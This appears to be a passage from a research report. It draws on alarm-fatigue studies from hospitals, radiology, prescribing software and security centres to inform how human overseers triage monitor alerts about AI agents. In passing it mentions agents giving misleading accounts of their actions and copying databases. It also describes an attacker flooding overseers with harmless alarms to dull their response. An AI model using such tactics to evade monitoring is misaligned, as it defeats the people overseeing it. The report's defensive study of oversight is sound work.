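This time, the four-level system was significantly better than the sensitive two-level one, but the three-level system was not. Responses to the four-level system again suggested collapse. Ten of its 14 users ignored nearly all the lower warnings, and half responded to nearly all the higher ones. Zirk and colleagues recommend four levels as a compromise for designers who could be held responsible if a stricter alarm missed a serious problem. That may be sensible for the designer, but flagging a problem doesn't make it any safer if everyone ignores warnings at that level.

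The stricter alarm's success may not carry over to AI monitoring, because that alarm still sounded for most of the problems. In the example of the 1,018 alarms, only those for the top ten sessions, which have an 80% chance of being serious, are as reliable as the stricter alarm was. They cover 8 of the 18 serious sessions that the monitor flagged. If the company set the threshold there, its overseers might well respond to every alarm, but they would never see the other ten serious sessions. A threshold of 10% would include five more of them, but fewer than a quarter of the alarms would be true, and many of the Berlin students stopped responding at that level.

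Manzey and colleagues also suggest that when misses are much worse than false alarms and operators can't check the alarms, employers should require a response to every alarm instead of leaving the decision to each operator. Airlines do this with collision-avoidance alerts in the cockpit. Overseers of AI agents could follow such a rule only if the list of alarms was short enough to finish.

### When people can check the alarm

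Overseers of AI agents can usually open the record behind an alarm, so the experiments that allowed checking are more relevant to them. Manzey and colleagues repeated their first experiment with 80 new students who could check the raw data. Each check took about eight seconds. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, nobody ignored more than nine in ten alarms, and most people checked nearly all of them. Decisions about alarms were 98% correct in that condition and 82% correct when 70% of alarms were true, because people who trusted the alarm were more likely to act on it without checking.

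The checks took time from the other task. When half the alarms or fewer were true, students completed about 61 orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment. They were also more cautious about missing a fault than about making an unnecessary repair. When 90% of alarms were true, they often accepted a 10% chance of an unnecessary repair, but when 10% were true, they rarely accepted the same chance of missing a fault. The penalties were equal, so the students apparently felt worse about ignoring an alarm than about obeying a false one.

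In a third experiment, with 60 students, each check took about 14 seconds, and people checked only slightly less often. A fourth experiment gave another 60 students a third task instead of the longer check. Those whose alarms were true 10% of the time ignored most of them, and 3 of the 12 ignored more than nine in ten. The amount of other work therefore seems to have mattered more than the length of each check. A company that wants overseers to keep opening doubtful cases may gain more by relieving them of other duties than by shortening the records they have to read. But a 14-second check is still much quicker than reading an agent's log, and the plant's raw data always showed whether an alarm was true.

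Graded alarms also lose much of their advantage when people can check the underlying data. In Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment, people who could check made equally few errors with two-level and three-level alarms. Those with three levels still completed more orders, partly because they made about 54 checks per 100 containers instead of 63. Most of that reduction came from acting on red alarms without looking at the data. The overseer in the rational-inattention model likewise stopped the ten most suspicious agents without reading their records. A company that requires a human check before it stops an agent would lose this benefit.

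Even the benefit to the other task may be unreliable. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey ran two further studies of graded alarms and checking, reported in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*. They varied the proportions of warnings and alarms and found no effect on performance. When they made checking more demanding, the graded alarm was no better than the two-level one.

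In other experiments, people see the evidence from the start, together with the machine's opinion. This resembles showing an AI's confidence beside its advice. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a Flinders University thesis, reports a series of tasks in which people judged a noisy signal with help from an automated aid. The aid improved their judgements, but they combined its information with their own far less efficiently than they could have, and they did about as well with yes-or-no advice as with graded advice. Three experiments then compared five formats: the raw signal level, a confidence rating, a likelihood ratio, a verbal description, and a verbal description combined with a position on the screen. A likelihood ratio states how much more probable the evidence is if there is a problem than if there isn't, so it is close to what a calibrated monitor could report. Bartlett and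 McCarley's *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* likewise found that the format made no difference to how much people depended on the aid.

Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, asked 18 graduate students to search X-ray images of luggage for knives, guns and other forbidden items. The computer gave its advice using either two messages ("danger" and "safe") or four (adding "warning" and "possible safe"). When the computer was right 70% or 80% of the time, the format made no significant difference. When it was right 90% of the time, students distinguished dangerous bags from safe ones better with two messages than with four, and with four they did worse than the computer alone.

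At that reliability, only 16 of every 100 images received one of the two intermediate messages, so the extra levels added little information. These levels may have encouraged students to overrule a computer that was usually right. But with only six people at each reliability setting, a few unusual participants could have produced the difference.

### Rare targets and graded marks

Radiologists and baggage screeners search many images that contain no target. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. The students who judged red balls in Dean and Neligh's experiment did something similar. In visual search, rarity makes people less ready to report a target, so they make fewer false alarms but miss more targets, though their ability to tell targets from harmless items may not change.

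Like other alarms for rare events, software that marks suspicious areas on medical scans produces mostly false alarms. Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe (2017) give the example of 1,000 breast scans that include five cancers. Software that marked all five, and made one false mark for every two scans, would produce about 500 marks, of which 1% were true. Radiologists therefore have some reason to distrust the marks, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists responded to only 30% of the correct ones.

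Cunningham and colleagues tested whether graded marks would be more useful than binary ones. Each screen showed six patches of coloured dots, and participants chose the patch that looked most like a target and rated how sure they were. The computer that marked the patches had separate information that participants couldn't see, much as a monitor may detect something an overseer would miss. Binary marks were rings around every patch above a threshold. Graded marks were rings around all six patches, coloured to show how suspicious each one was.

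In the first experiment, with 15 people and targets on half the screens, participants had a higher AUC with graded marks than with binary ones and took about as long to decide. A second experiment, with 12 people, compared target rates of 50% and 10%. The advantage of graded marks was similar at both rates but weak, and was significant only against binary marks with a low threshold, not against those with a higher one. Changing the threshold of the binary marks had no effect, unlike in the Berlin plant, perhaps because participants always looked at the patches themselves.

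People missed a larger share of targets at the 10% rate in every format. Graded marks helped people tell targets from other patches but didn't eliminate this low-prevalence effect. Similarly, an overseer with a more informative report might rank cases better but still dismiss them too readily when nearly all are harmless.

In a third experiment, again with 15 people, participants did better with graded marks on only the patches above the threshold than with binary marks, and not significantly worse than when every patch had a graded mark. A monitor could probably do the same by showing a level or probability for each flagged session and nothing for the other 99,000. Cunningham and colleagues call the overall benefit of graded marks modest and consider the low share of correct marks a much bigger problem than the format of the marks.

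### Shorter alerts for drone operators

The wording of an alert also affects how much attention it takes. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) asked 114 people to watch 24 changing numbers that described four delivery drones and to click each number that became critical. Each scene lasted about 17 seconds and contained three or four problems. Beforehand, participants read a briefing that warned of either most of the coming problems or only a few.

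One group had a voice assistant that announced each problem in full, such as "drone 3, battery low", in the order the problems arose. When its speaking time ran out, it could only beep. The other group's assistant took the briefing into account. If participants already expected trouble with drone 3's battery, it might say only "battery low" or nothing, and use the saved time to announce something unexpected.

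Participants with the second assistant detected 85.8% of problems, compared with 78.5% for the other participants. The gain was largest, at 11.5 percentage points, when the briefing had covered few of the problems, and was too small to distinguish from chance when it had covered most of them. The short alerts took 1.7 seconds on average, compared with 2.8 for the full ones. People eventually found a correct target after 95% of the short alerts and 98% of the full ones. The first assistant had no time left to announce any of the problems that arose late in a scene, and participants caught fewer than half of those.

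The experiment varied the wording of alerts, their timing and which problems were announced, but it didn't vary uncertainty. Every spoken alert was true, and neither assistant gave a probability or a level, so the result doesn't favour one of those formats over another. It suggests that a monitor should leave out what the overseer already knows when time is short. For example, a report on the failed backup could omit the agent's assignment and start with the copy of the customer database. But the second assistant also had exact information about what each participant had read. A monitor would have to infer what an overseer remembered, and a wrong inference could make a short alert incomprehensible.

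### Long shifts, experts and very rare events

The Berlin tests lasted about 10 to 26 minutes, and participants had just practised with the alarm and knew exactly how reliable it was. An overseer might use the same monitor for months while the agents, the attacks and the threshold change. The experiments can show that people discount an unreliable alarm almost at once, but they can't show whether people later tire of it or still distinguish between its levels after thousands of false warnings. Studies of how quickly nurses respond to real alarms come closer to an overseer's conditions.

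Nearly all the participants in the alarm experiments were students, and a mistake cost them a few cents. Experts may read the evidence better and care more about a miss, but Cunningham and colleagues cite studies that found the low-prevalence effect in radiologists, airport screeners and specialists who examine cells for cancer. Experience could also make an overseer quicker to dismiss alarms that resemble earlier false ones, including the rare alarm that is true.

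Very rare events are the hardest to study because a short experiment would include too few of them. In most of the Berlin comparisons of graded alarms, 30% of containers were faulty, whereas only 0.02% of sessions in the monitoring example were serious. Even if researchers used only flagged sessions, of which 1.8% were serious, each participant would need about 1,700 alarms to see 30 true ones. That would take almost five hours at six alarms a minute, or about 140 hours at five minutes a case. The lowest share of true alarms in the Berlin experiments was 10%, and at that level the busiest students already ignored most alarms.

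## What hospital alarms show about alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue means responding more slowly, or not at all, after hearing many alarms that need no action. Hospitals are a better place to look for it than the Berlin experiments, because nurses hear alarms all day for years and few of them need action. But researchers have mostly watched nurses at work, without controlling which alarms they heard.

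### How a bedside monitor produces a verdict

A bedside monitor measures a patient's heart rate, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a reading (the score) crosses a preset limit (the threshold). If the lower limit for oxygen saturation is 90%, a reading of 89% sets off the alarm. Some monitors also wait before sounding the alarm. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* gives the example of an alarm for a saturation of 84% that lasted more than 10 seconds.

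An alarm that sounds when a reading crosses a limit gives a verdict. The nurse who hears it doesn't learn how likely it is that the patient needs help. A loose sensor and a failing lung can trigger the same sound. Many monitors use different sounds for different alarm levels, but the levels usually depend on how extreme the reading is, and a loose sensor can also produce an extreme reading.

*Interventions to address alarm fatigue of critical care nurses* (Stirner, Rester and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 150 to 350 alarms per intensive care patient per day.

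### Video from a children's hospital

*Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) is based on 210 hours of video of 36 nurses and 40 patients at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. Half of the sessions were in intensive care and half on a general ward. The cameras recorded 5,070 alarms. Research assistants and then a physician judged whether each one was actionable, meaning that it was accurate and that staff intervened or consulted a colleague at the bedside, or should have.

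The researchers analysed 2,445 alarms about a patient's condition. In intensive care, 87.1% of these alarms needed no action, and on the ward 99.0% needed none. Many of the alarms that needed no action were still accurate, since about three-quarters of all the intensive care alarms reflected the patient's real state. On the ward, 87% of the 266 heart-rate alarms were accurate and none needed action. An AI monitor can have the same problem if it correctly reports that an agent used another team's access key, but the agent had a harmless reason. A more accurate detector wouldn't remove such alarms.

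For most alarms about a patient's condition, the nurse also received a text message with the room number and the word "monitor". The researchers timed how long nurses took to enter the room or look in through a door or window, using only potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. They then compared these times with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous 120 minutes:

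| Unit | Non-actionable alarms in the previous 120 minutes | Alarms timed | Minutes until nurses had responded to half | Minutes until they had responded to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 | 18.6 |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 | 22.5 |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Ward | 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 | 25.0 |
| Ward | 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 | 44.6 |
| Ward | 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 | 63.8 |

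Response times rose significantly with alarm exposure in both units. Between the lowest and highest exposure groups, the response time estimated by a statistical model rose from 2.8 to 8.5 minutes in intensive care and from 7.7 to 15.6 minutes on the ward. But the typical response on the ward was no slower after 80 alarms than after a handful. The increase there came from the slowest responses, some of which took over an hour.

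The sample was too small to adjust for workload or how ill the patients were. The researchers had also looked first for nurses whose patients set off the most alarms, and they filmed only during the day on weekdays. They concluded that alarm fatigue could explain the pattern and called for a larger study.

### The larger study

That study followed in 2017, with 551 hours of video of 38 nurses and 100 children at the same hospital. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, or 0.4%. The median response time, after statistical adjustment, was 10.4 minutes. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports how it varied, and the last column of the table suggests reasons other than fatigue:

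| When nurses responded faster | Minutes | Comparison | Minutes | A possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm was for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 | Other alarms | 10.4 | Delay could be fatal |
| The nurse had one patient | 3.5 | More than two patients | 10.6 | Less other work |
| The nurse had under a year's experience | 4.4 | A year or more | 8.8 | Less practice at judging alarms |
| The child was under the complex care service | 5.3 | Other children | 11.1 | The child was more likely to need help |
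| An earlier alarm had needed intervention | 5.5 | None had | 10.7 | The next alarm was more likely to matter |
| No family in the room | 6.3 | Family present | 11.7 | Nobody else could call for help |

The number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours no longer affected response time, although that effect had been the main finding in 2015. This weakens the case that a burst of useless alarms slows nurses down for the next few hours. It doesn't rule out a longer-term effect, because the study had no comparison group of nurses who worked without useless alarms. The slower responses of experienced nurses could reflect good judgement or years of learned indifference.

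Nurses also responded a little more slowly with each hour of a shift, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* Ordinary tiredness alone could explain this. Nurses responded to actionable alarms in under a minute on average, and the hospital concludes that they were very good at predicting which alarms would matter. This evidence is encouraging but not strong, because it comes from at most 50 actionable alarms.

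### Fatigue or judgement

A nurse who never tired could still respond more slowly to a patient with many false alarms. Suppose that 2% of alarms are actionable for half of the patients on a ward and none are for the other half, so that the average is 1%. After 80 harmless alarms from one patient, the chance that this patient is in the first half falls from 50% to about 17%, and the chance that the next alarm is actionable falls from 1% to about 0.3%. It would be sensible to respond to that patient last, just as it was sensible to dismiss unlikely alarms in the rational-inattention model.

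*Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit (2019)* comes closer to showing what nurses were thinking. Observers shadowed nine nurses in two-hour blocks and asked them to think aloud as they responded to alarms. In 30 of the 45 cases where nurses noticed an alarm from outside the patient's room, they decided not to enter. They explained that the alarm had been brief, a relative or colleague was with the child, or they had recently checked the child. Only 14 of the 207 responses led to a clinical intervention, such as suctioning or a change in oxygen.

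The researchers take this as a sign that when nurses don't respond, it is often because they judge a response unnecessary, not because they are fatigued. But the observers counted only alarms that a nurse mentioned aloud. In the sessions with complete data, the monitors recorded 483 alarms and the observers noted responses to 175, or 36%. Any alarms that nurses had become too desensitised to notice would be among the other 64%, which the study doesn't explain. Some nurses also said they couldn't hear one patient's alarm from another patient's room. People asked to think aloud may also give better reasons than the ones they normally act on, and nobody checked whether the nurses were right to stay away.

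The disagreement is partly about what "alarm fatigue" means. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) note in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* that the field has no agreed definition. The 2015 study found alarm fatigue if the term covers any slow response to frequent alarms. But neither video study directly measured a loss of the ability or will to respond to alarms that deserve it, which is another possible definition.

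An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would randomly assign nurses with similar patients and workloads to hear more or fewer non-actionable alarms, then time their responses to identical test alarms. They would have to vary the number of alarms separately from the share that are true. If nurses slowed down when the number doubled but the share stayed the same, the cause would probably be fatigue or lack of time. If they slowed down when only the share fell, they might just be adjusting to the alarms' reliability. The researchers would also have to control what nurses knew about each patient, since this predicted response times so well.

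A hospital can hardly add useless alarms to a working ward, but an AI company could run this experiment fairly easily. It could plant the same synthetic attacks in queues with different numbers of harmless cases, assign overseers to the queues at random, and have a second team check the real cases for anything the overseers missed.

### Severe alarms under a heavy load

Alarm levels may keep overloaded staff from neglecting the most urgent alarms. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months. The monitors used one level for severe problems such as a stopped heart, another for milder ones such as an oxygen saturation between 80% and 90%, and a third for technical faults. Staff confirmed severe alarms after a median of 11 seconds and milder ones after 132 seconds.

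With 100 more alarms an hour, the median response time would rise by about 0.8 seconds for severe alarms and 21 seconds for milder ones. These are increases of about 7% and 16%, so the relative difference is smaller than the difference in seconds suggests. The comparison is also flawed because staff had to silence severe alarms by hand, whereas milder ones went quiet when the patient's readings returned to normal, so staff had less reason to confirm them quickly. Pressing a button to confirm an alarm also doesn't show that anyone examined the patient.

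Still, the pattern agrees with the Philadelphia nurses' fast response to lethal rhythms and the Berlin students' near-perfect response to red alarms. When people have too many alarms, they seem to neglect the lower levels first. A company that uses graded alerts for AI agents should therefore expect overloaded overseers to miss medium alerts before high ones, and should check the medium alerts for missed cases.

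### Changes that reduced alarms

*Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) found eight studies of practical ways to reduce alarms. The simplest way was to change the alarm threshold. In a randomised trial in a recovery room, lowering the oxygen limit from 90% to 85% cut alarms by 61%. But 6% of the patients with the lower limit had truly low oxygen for more than a minute, compared with 2% of the others, presumably because staff were alerted later and so took longer to correct it.

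Delaying alarms is attractive because many of them are short. In a Kenyan newborn unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reported 565,413 alarms, of which 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. In the recovery-room trial, the researchers calculated that a 15-second delay would have removed about as many alarms as the lower limit did. It would also have delayed detection of sudden, severe drops in oxygen. For an AI monitor, a delay would mean waiting to see whether a suspicious agent corrects itself. That may be reasonable when the agent is editing a draft, but an agent can copy a database to a stranger's account before the delay ends.

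Better sensors avoid this trade-off because they remove false alarms without hiding true ones. In another randomised trial, disposable heart-monitor wires produced 29% fewer alarms for lost or failed signals than reusable wires, but no fewer alarms from other interference. In a before-and-after study, replacing the electrodes every day was followed by 46% fewer alarms per bed, but the researchers reported no statistical test. The studies that checked for adverse effects found none with either method. In the Swedish emergency departments, about 85% of alarms were technical, so sensor faults can cause most alarms. An AI company might similarly reduce false alarms by fixing incomplete logs or dealing with a harmless scheduled job that its monitor flags every night.

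Some hospitals achieved larger reductions by making several changes at once. On one children's ward, alarms fell from 180 to 40 per patient per day after staff adjusted limits, added delays, changed electrodes daily and took patients off monitors sooner. They reported no missed emergencies. At another hospital, rescue events fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges, and transfers to intensive care also fell. But at the same time, that hospital had begun to monitor every patient's oxygen, so better detection could explain the improvement. Only five of the eight studies measured safety.

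A decade later, there is more evidence, but it is not much stronger. Stirner and colleagues found 17 studies of ways to reduce alarm fatigue among intensive care nurses. Only one was a randomised trial, which tested a training course on 93 nurses. Twelve studies reported less alarm fatigue, although only eight of the 17 measured it directly. The improvement was statistically significant in just three. In three studies, the number of alarms went up. The researchers could not recommend a particular method and called for more work on whether reducing alarm fatigue helps patients.

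Another review, *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026), associates programmes that combine several changes with fewer non-actionable alarms and safer monitoring. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026), also a review, is more cautious. It concludes that the evidence doesn't show that combined programmes work better than single changes, and that little of it directly concerns how well staff watch over patients. The more cautious view fits the studies better, because a drop in alarms could help nurses miss fewer problems but could also mean that the monitors are failing to detect some.

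Eleven of the 17 studies in Stirner and colleagues' review had nurses adjust the limits to suit each patient. This is practical because one threshold rarely suits everyone, but it depends on usable equipment. Sowan, Staggers and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, asked 30 intensive care nurses to do 40 common tasks on their units' monitors. Half of the nurses failed to change the lower limit for average blood pressure to 65. Overseers who are allowed to set their own thresholds could likewise leave the default in place because they can't find the setting.

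Nurses can also respond faster without any change to the alarms. In *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, response times fell by about 15–23% in the group that used a reminder tool. This suggests that some of the delay comes from habit, which training might correct more cheaply than a new monitor would.

### Sepsis warnings

Bedside alarms react to a single reading, but hospitals also use predictive models that, like AI monitors, combine many pieces of information into a score. The best-known examples warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. The software company Epic supplied such a model with its medical records system, and each hospital chose how high the score had to be to trigger an alert.

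*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model had an AUC of 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the threshold tested, it flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Changing the format of the alerts could not have fixed the score's poor separation of patients with sepsis from those without it.

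Those figures describe a model that Epic has since replaced. The health news site STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had changed how the model defined the onset of sepsis and made it rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. Epic also advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients before using it. Relying on doctors' orders had been a serious weakness, because a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the original model at the same Michigan hospital system and found that it did about as well as chance on predictions made before clinicians had begun to act on their suspicions. An AI monitor trained on cases that employees had reported could likewise give sessions high scores only after somebody had become suspicious.

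A weak model can still help if someone acts on its alerts. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues tested Epic's original model in an American emergency department (*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration Using a Provider and Pharmacist Facing Sepsis Early Warning System*, 2022). They randomly assigned 598 patients to standard care with or without an alert, which was shown in the patient's record and sent to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it. Patients in the alert group also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital.

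A much larger trial, *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024), found fewer deaths when staff could see the alerts. It included about 60,000 patients on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. The alert used a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. Each ward started showing alerts to staff at a randomly chosen time, and before then the system only recorded them. After adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with visible alerts.

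Both trials compared a verdict with no alert, so they can't show whether a probability or a ranked list would have done better. They do show that verdicts from imperfect systems can improve outcomes in a busy workplace. An AI company could also test a new monitor with silent alerts, as the Saudi trial did. It could hide the alerts from some teams but log them, show them to other teams, and compare how much harm the agents caused in each group.

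### What a nurse can see and an overseer can't

A nurse can check an alarm in seconds by looking through a window and seeing that the child is pink, breathing and playing. This evidence is largely independent of the monitor. An overseer usually has only the agent's record, which may take minutes to read and may include the agent's misleading account of what it did. Dismissing the same share of alerts as nurses do could therefore be dangerous in AI monitoring, even if it is safe on a ward.

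Much of the nurses' good judgement came from knowing the patient. A text with only a room number and the word "monitor" provides almost none of that context, and a bare "flagged" from an AI monitor provides little more. The monitor's report could supply some of it by including the agent's assignment and the outcome of its earlier alarms. But an agent's history is less trustworthy than a patient's, because an attacker who knew that overseers discount repeated false alarms could deliberately set off dozens of harmless ones before doing any damage.

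The nurses in the 2019 study sometimes relied on a parent, who could see the child, to call them. Many neonatal nurses in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* reported responding faster when parents were in the room, so it isn't clear how much this matters even in hospitals. AI agents often work with nobody watching. Overseers who share a queue may also each assume that someone else has taken a case. Almost all the Swedish emergency staff told Johansson and colleagues that the whole team was responsible for alarms, and one physician described colleagues ignoring them as somebody else's problem. Assigning each flagged session to a named overseer would reduce that risk whichever format the monitor uses.

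## Ranked queues and priority tiers in working organisations

Many people who deal with warnings work from a list. Radiologists open scans from a worklist, security analysts work through queues of alerts, and child-welfare staff decide which calls to investigate. An organisation that gives these people a new detector can use it to mark suspicious cases or to move them up the list. A mark helps only if somebody notices it and chooses to open that case early. If the case is moved up, people who simply take the next item will reach it sooner.

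### Marking a scan or moving it

Bleeding inside the skull needs quick treatment, but a CT scan that shows it may sit in a worklist behind dozens that show nothing urgent. O'Neill and colleagues (2021) compared three ways of telling radiologists that software had found a possible bleed. The study ran in a busy neuroradiology practice in Dallas between September 2017 and March 2019. At first, the finding appeared in a pop-up window on a side monitor. Later, a mark appeared beside the scan in the worklist. In the last phase, marked scans also moved up the list.

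Neither the pop-up nor the mark changed how long scans waited, compared with earlier records. Once marked scans moved up the list, they waited about 12 minutes, while scans without a mark waited 15 to 16. Routine scans benefited most, since they start with the lowest priority. Waiting made up more than 90% of the time until their reports were ready, according to Health Imaging's *AI tells radiologists which CTs to read next*.

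The study covered 6,696 scans, according to *Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging*, a systematic review by Wenderott, Krups and colleagues (2024). The study is close to a field test of a verdict against a ranking, because the software and its findings stayed the same while the delivery changed. But the phases ran one after another, so staffing or habits could have changed too. The gap of three or four minutes is also between scans with and without a suspected bleed, which may differ in other ways.

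Another hospital got a similar result with a pop-up alone. Savage and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage*, compared 3,716 head scans read without AI and 6,238 read with it. Reports on scans that showed bleeding took 147 minutes without AI and 150 minutes with it. An AI company that adds a red label to suspicious sessions but leaves them in order of arrival might likewise review them no faster.

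Moving flagged scans up the queue can save hours where routine scans wait that long. In *Advanced machine learning in action* (Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues, 2018), software upgraded 94 of 347 routine head scans to urgent over three months, and 60 of those 94 showed bleeding. Radiologists got to the upgraded scans after a median of 19 minutes, compared with about eight and a half hours for the rest. In Ginat's *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* (2021), outpatient scans that the software flagged waited 70 minutes on average, while unflagged ones waited about 11 hours. Flagging made no significant difference to waits for emergency scans, probably because radiologists already read them first.

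### When a new order saves time

Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, offer an explanation for why results differ so much between hospitals. The researchers, from the US Food and Drug Administration and the University of Chicago, analysed 11,252 chest scans of patients who might have a blood clot in the lung. They measured how long patients with a clot waited for a first report before and after the hospital began to move suspicious scans up the list:

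| | Working hours | Nights, weekends and holidays |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between new scans of all kinds | 2.2 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| Share of three radiologists' time needed | 94% | 64% |
| Average wait for a report, before | 68.9 minutes | 44.8 minutes |
| Average wait for a report, after | 46.7 minutes | 42.0 minutes |
| Time saved | 22.2 minutes | 2.8 minutes (not significant) |

The second row follows from the researchers' estimate that a scan takes about 6.15 minutes to read, so three radiologists can finish one every 2.05 minutes. Moving a scan ahead saves a lot of time at 94% of capacity, when long queues build up, but at 64% there are often no other scans waiting. In the researchers' model, a fourth radiologist during working hours would have nearly eliminated the saving.

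The model also predicts that when software gives priority to more and more scans, the saving grows at first, then levels off and shrinks as false positives get in front of real clots. If every scan had priority, the saving would disappear.

This was a before-and-after study whose later period began around the end of 2019, so most of that period fell in the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers also discarded about a third of the scans because their recorded times were impossible. Still, the model's predictions were close to the observed savings in both busy and quiet hours, which makes the explanation more credible.

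When overseers receive 1,018 alarms and can examine only 100, the order of the alarms determines which cases anyone reads. This is why, in the earlier calculation, overseers found about seven times as many serious sessions with the ranked list as with unordered verdicts.

Reading a case sooner helps only if the next step is also quick. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 93,326 chest X-rays that British family doctors ordered. On randomly chosen days, X-rays with suspicious findings got priority. The median time to a radiologist's report fell from 47 to 34 hours, according to University Hospitals Birmingham's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*. But patients who went on to have a CT scan waited a median of 53 days with or without prioritisation. For the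 558 people with lung cancer, the median time to diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 days without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers advise against reordering worklists in this setting.

Thirteen hours is a small part of a month and a half. Similarly, a better queue of AI monitoring alerts would help a company little if an overseer who found a hijacked agent had to wait two days for someone with the authority to stop it.

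Across medical imaging, the evidence that AI speeds up work is weaker than individual success stories suggest. Wenderott and colleagues found that 22 of 33 studies reported faster work with AI, but their three meta-analyses, which drew on 12 studies, showed no significant effect. They rated only one of 45 non-randomised studies as having a low risk of bias.

### Drug-interaction alerts and severity tiers

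Prescribing software warns doctors when two drugs may interact harmfully, and doctors can usually override the warning. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reported that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 "very severe" alerts between 2019 and 2021. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that physicians at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts in 2020.

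Doctors who override a warning often say they will follow its advice. The most common reasons for overrides in the Saudi hospital were that the physician would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27%). In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. But the doctor had not acted in those cases, so prescribers can judge most alerts correctly and still miss the important ones.

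Severity tiers are a common remedy. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* describes a comparison by Paterno and colleagues (2009), who used 2004 alert data from two hospitals. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital where the software sorted alerts by severity, compared with 34% at the hospital without tiers.

The difference is striking, but a comparison of one hospital with tiers and one without is weak evidence that the tiers caused it, however many alerts each hospital had. Other differences between the hospitals, such as training, patients, supervision or screen layout, could also have affected every alert. A rate of exactly 100% would also be expected if the software prevented clinicians from going ahead with the most dangerous combinations, in which case the rate would reflect the restriction and not the clinicians' attention.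 A more convincing study would introduce tiers in many hospitals or wards at randomly chosen times, as the Saudi sepsis trial did with its alerts.

A severe label doesn't guarantee a response, since the teaching hospital's doctors overrode nearly nine in ten "very severe" alerts. Almost half of these came from one combination of two kinds of blood thinner. The software searched over too long a period and left out relevant facts about the patient, such as heart measurements. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* notes that the companies that supply these ratings usually have to judge severity for a generic patient. The experts in that paper supported tiers but had not agreed on how many to use or what to call them.

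An AI monitor could repeat this mistake by rating every use of another team's access key as "high", regardless of the agent's assignment. Designers should check which few patterns produce most of the top-tier alerts, because correcting the rating of one pattern might halve their number.

### Security operations centres

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks. Its work may be the closest existing equivalent to overseeing AI agents, because analysts read activity logs, most alerts are harmless and attackers try to hide. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 115 million network alerts from one centre over four years, about 79,000 a day. The centre had recorded 227 successful attacks in 20 years.

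For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 analysts. The analysts attributed most of their false positives to "benign triggers", which are accurate alerts set off by harmless activity, such as an employee doing something unusual but permitted. Nurses in the Philadelphia video study had the same problem with accurate heart-rate alarms that needed no action. The analysts wanted alarms to come with an explanation and context about the organisation. These findings are self-reported, so the 99% in the title is an impression rather than a measured rate.

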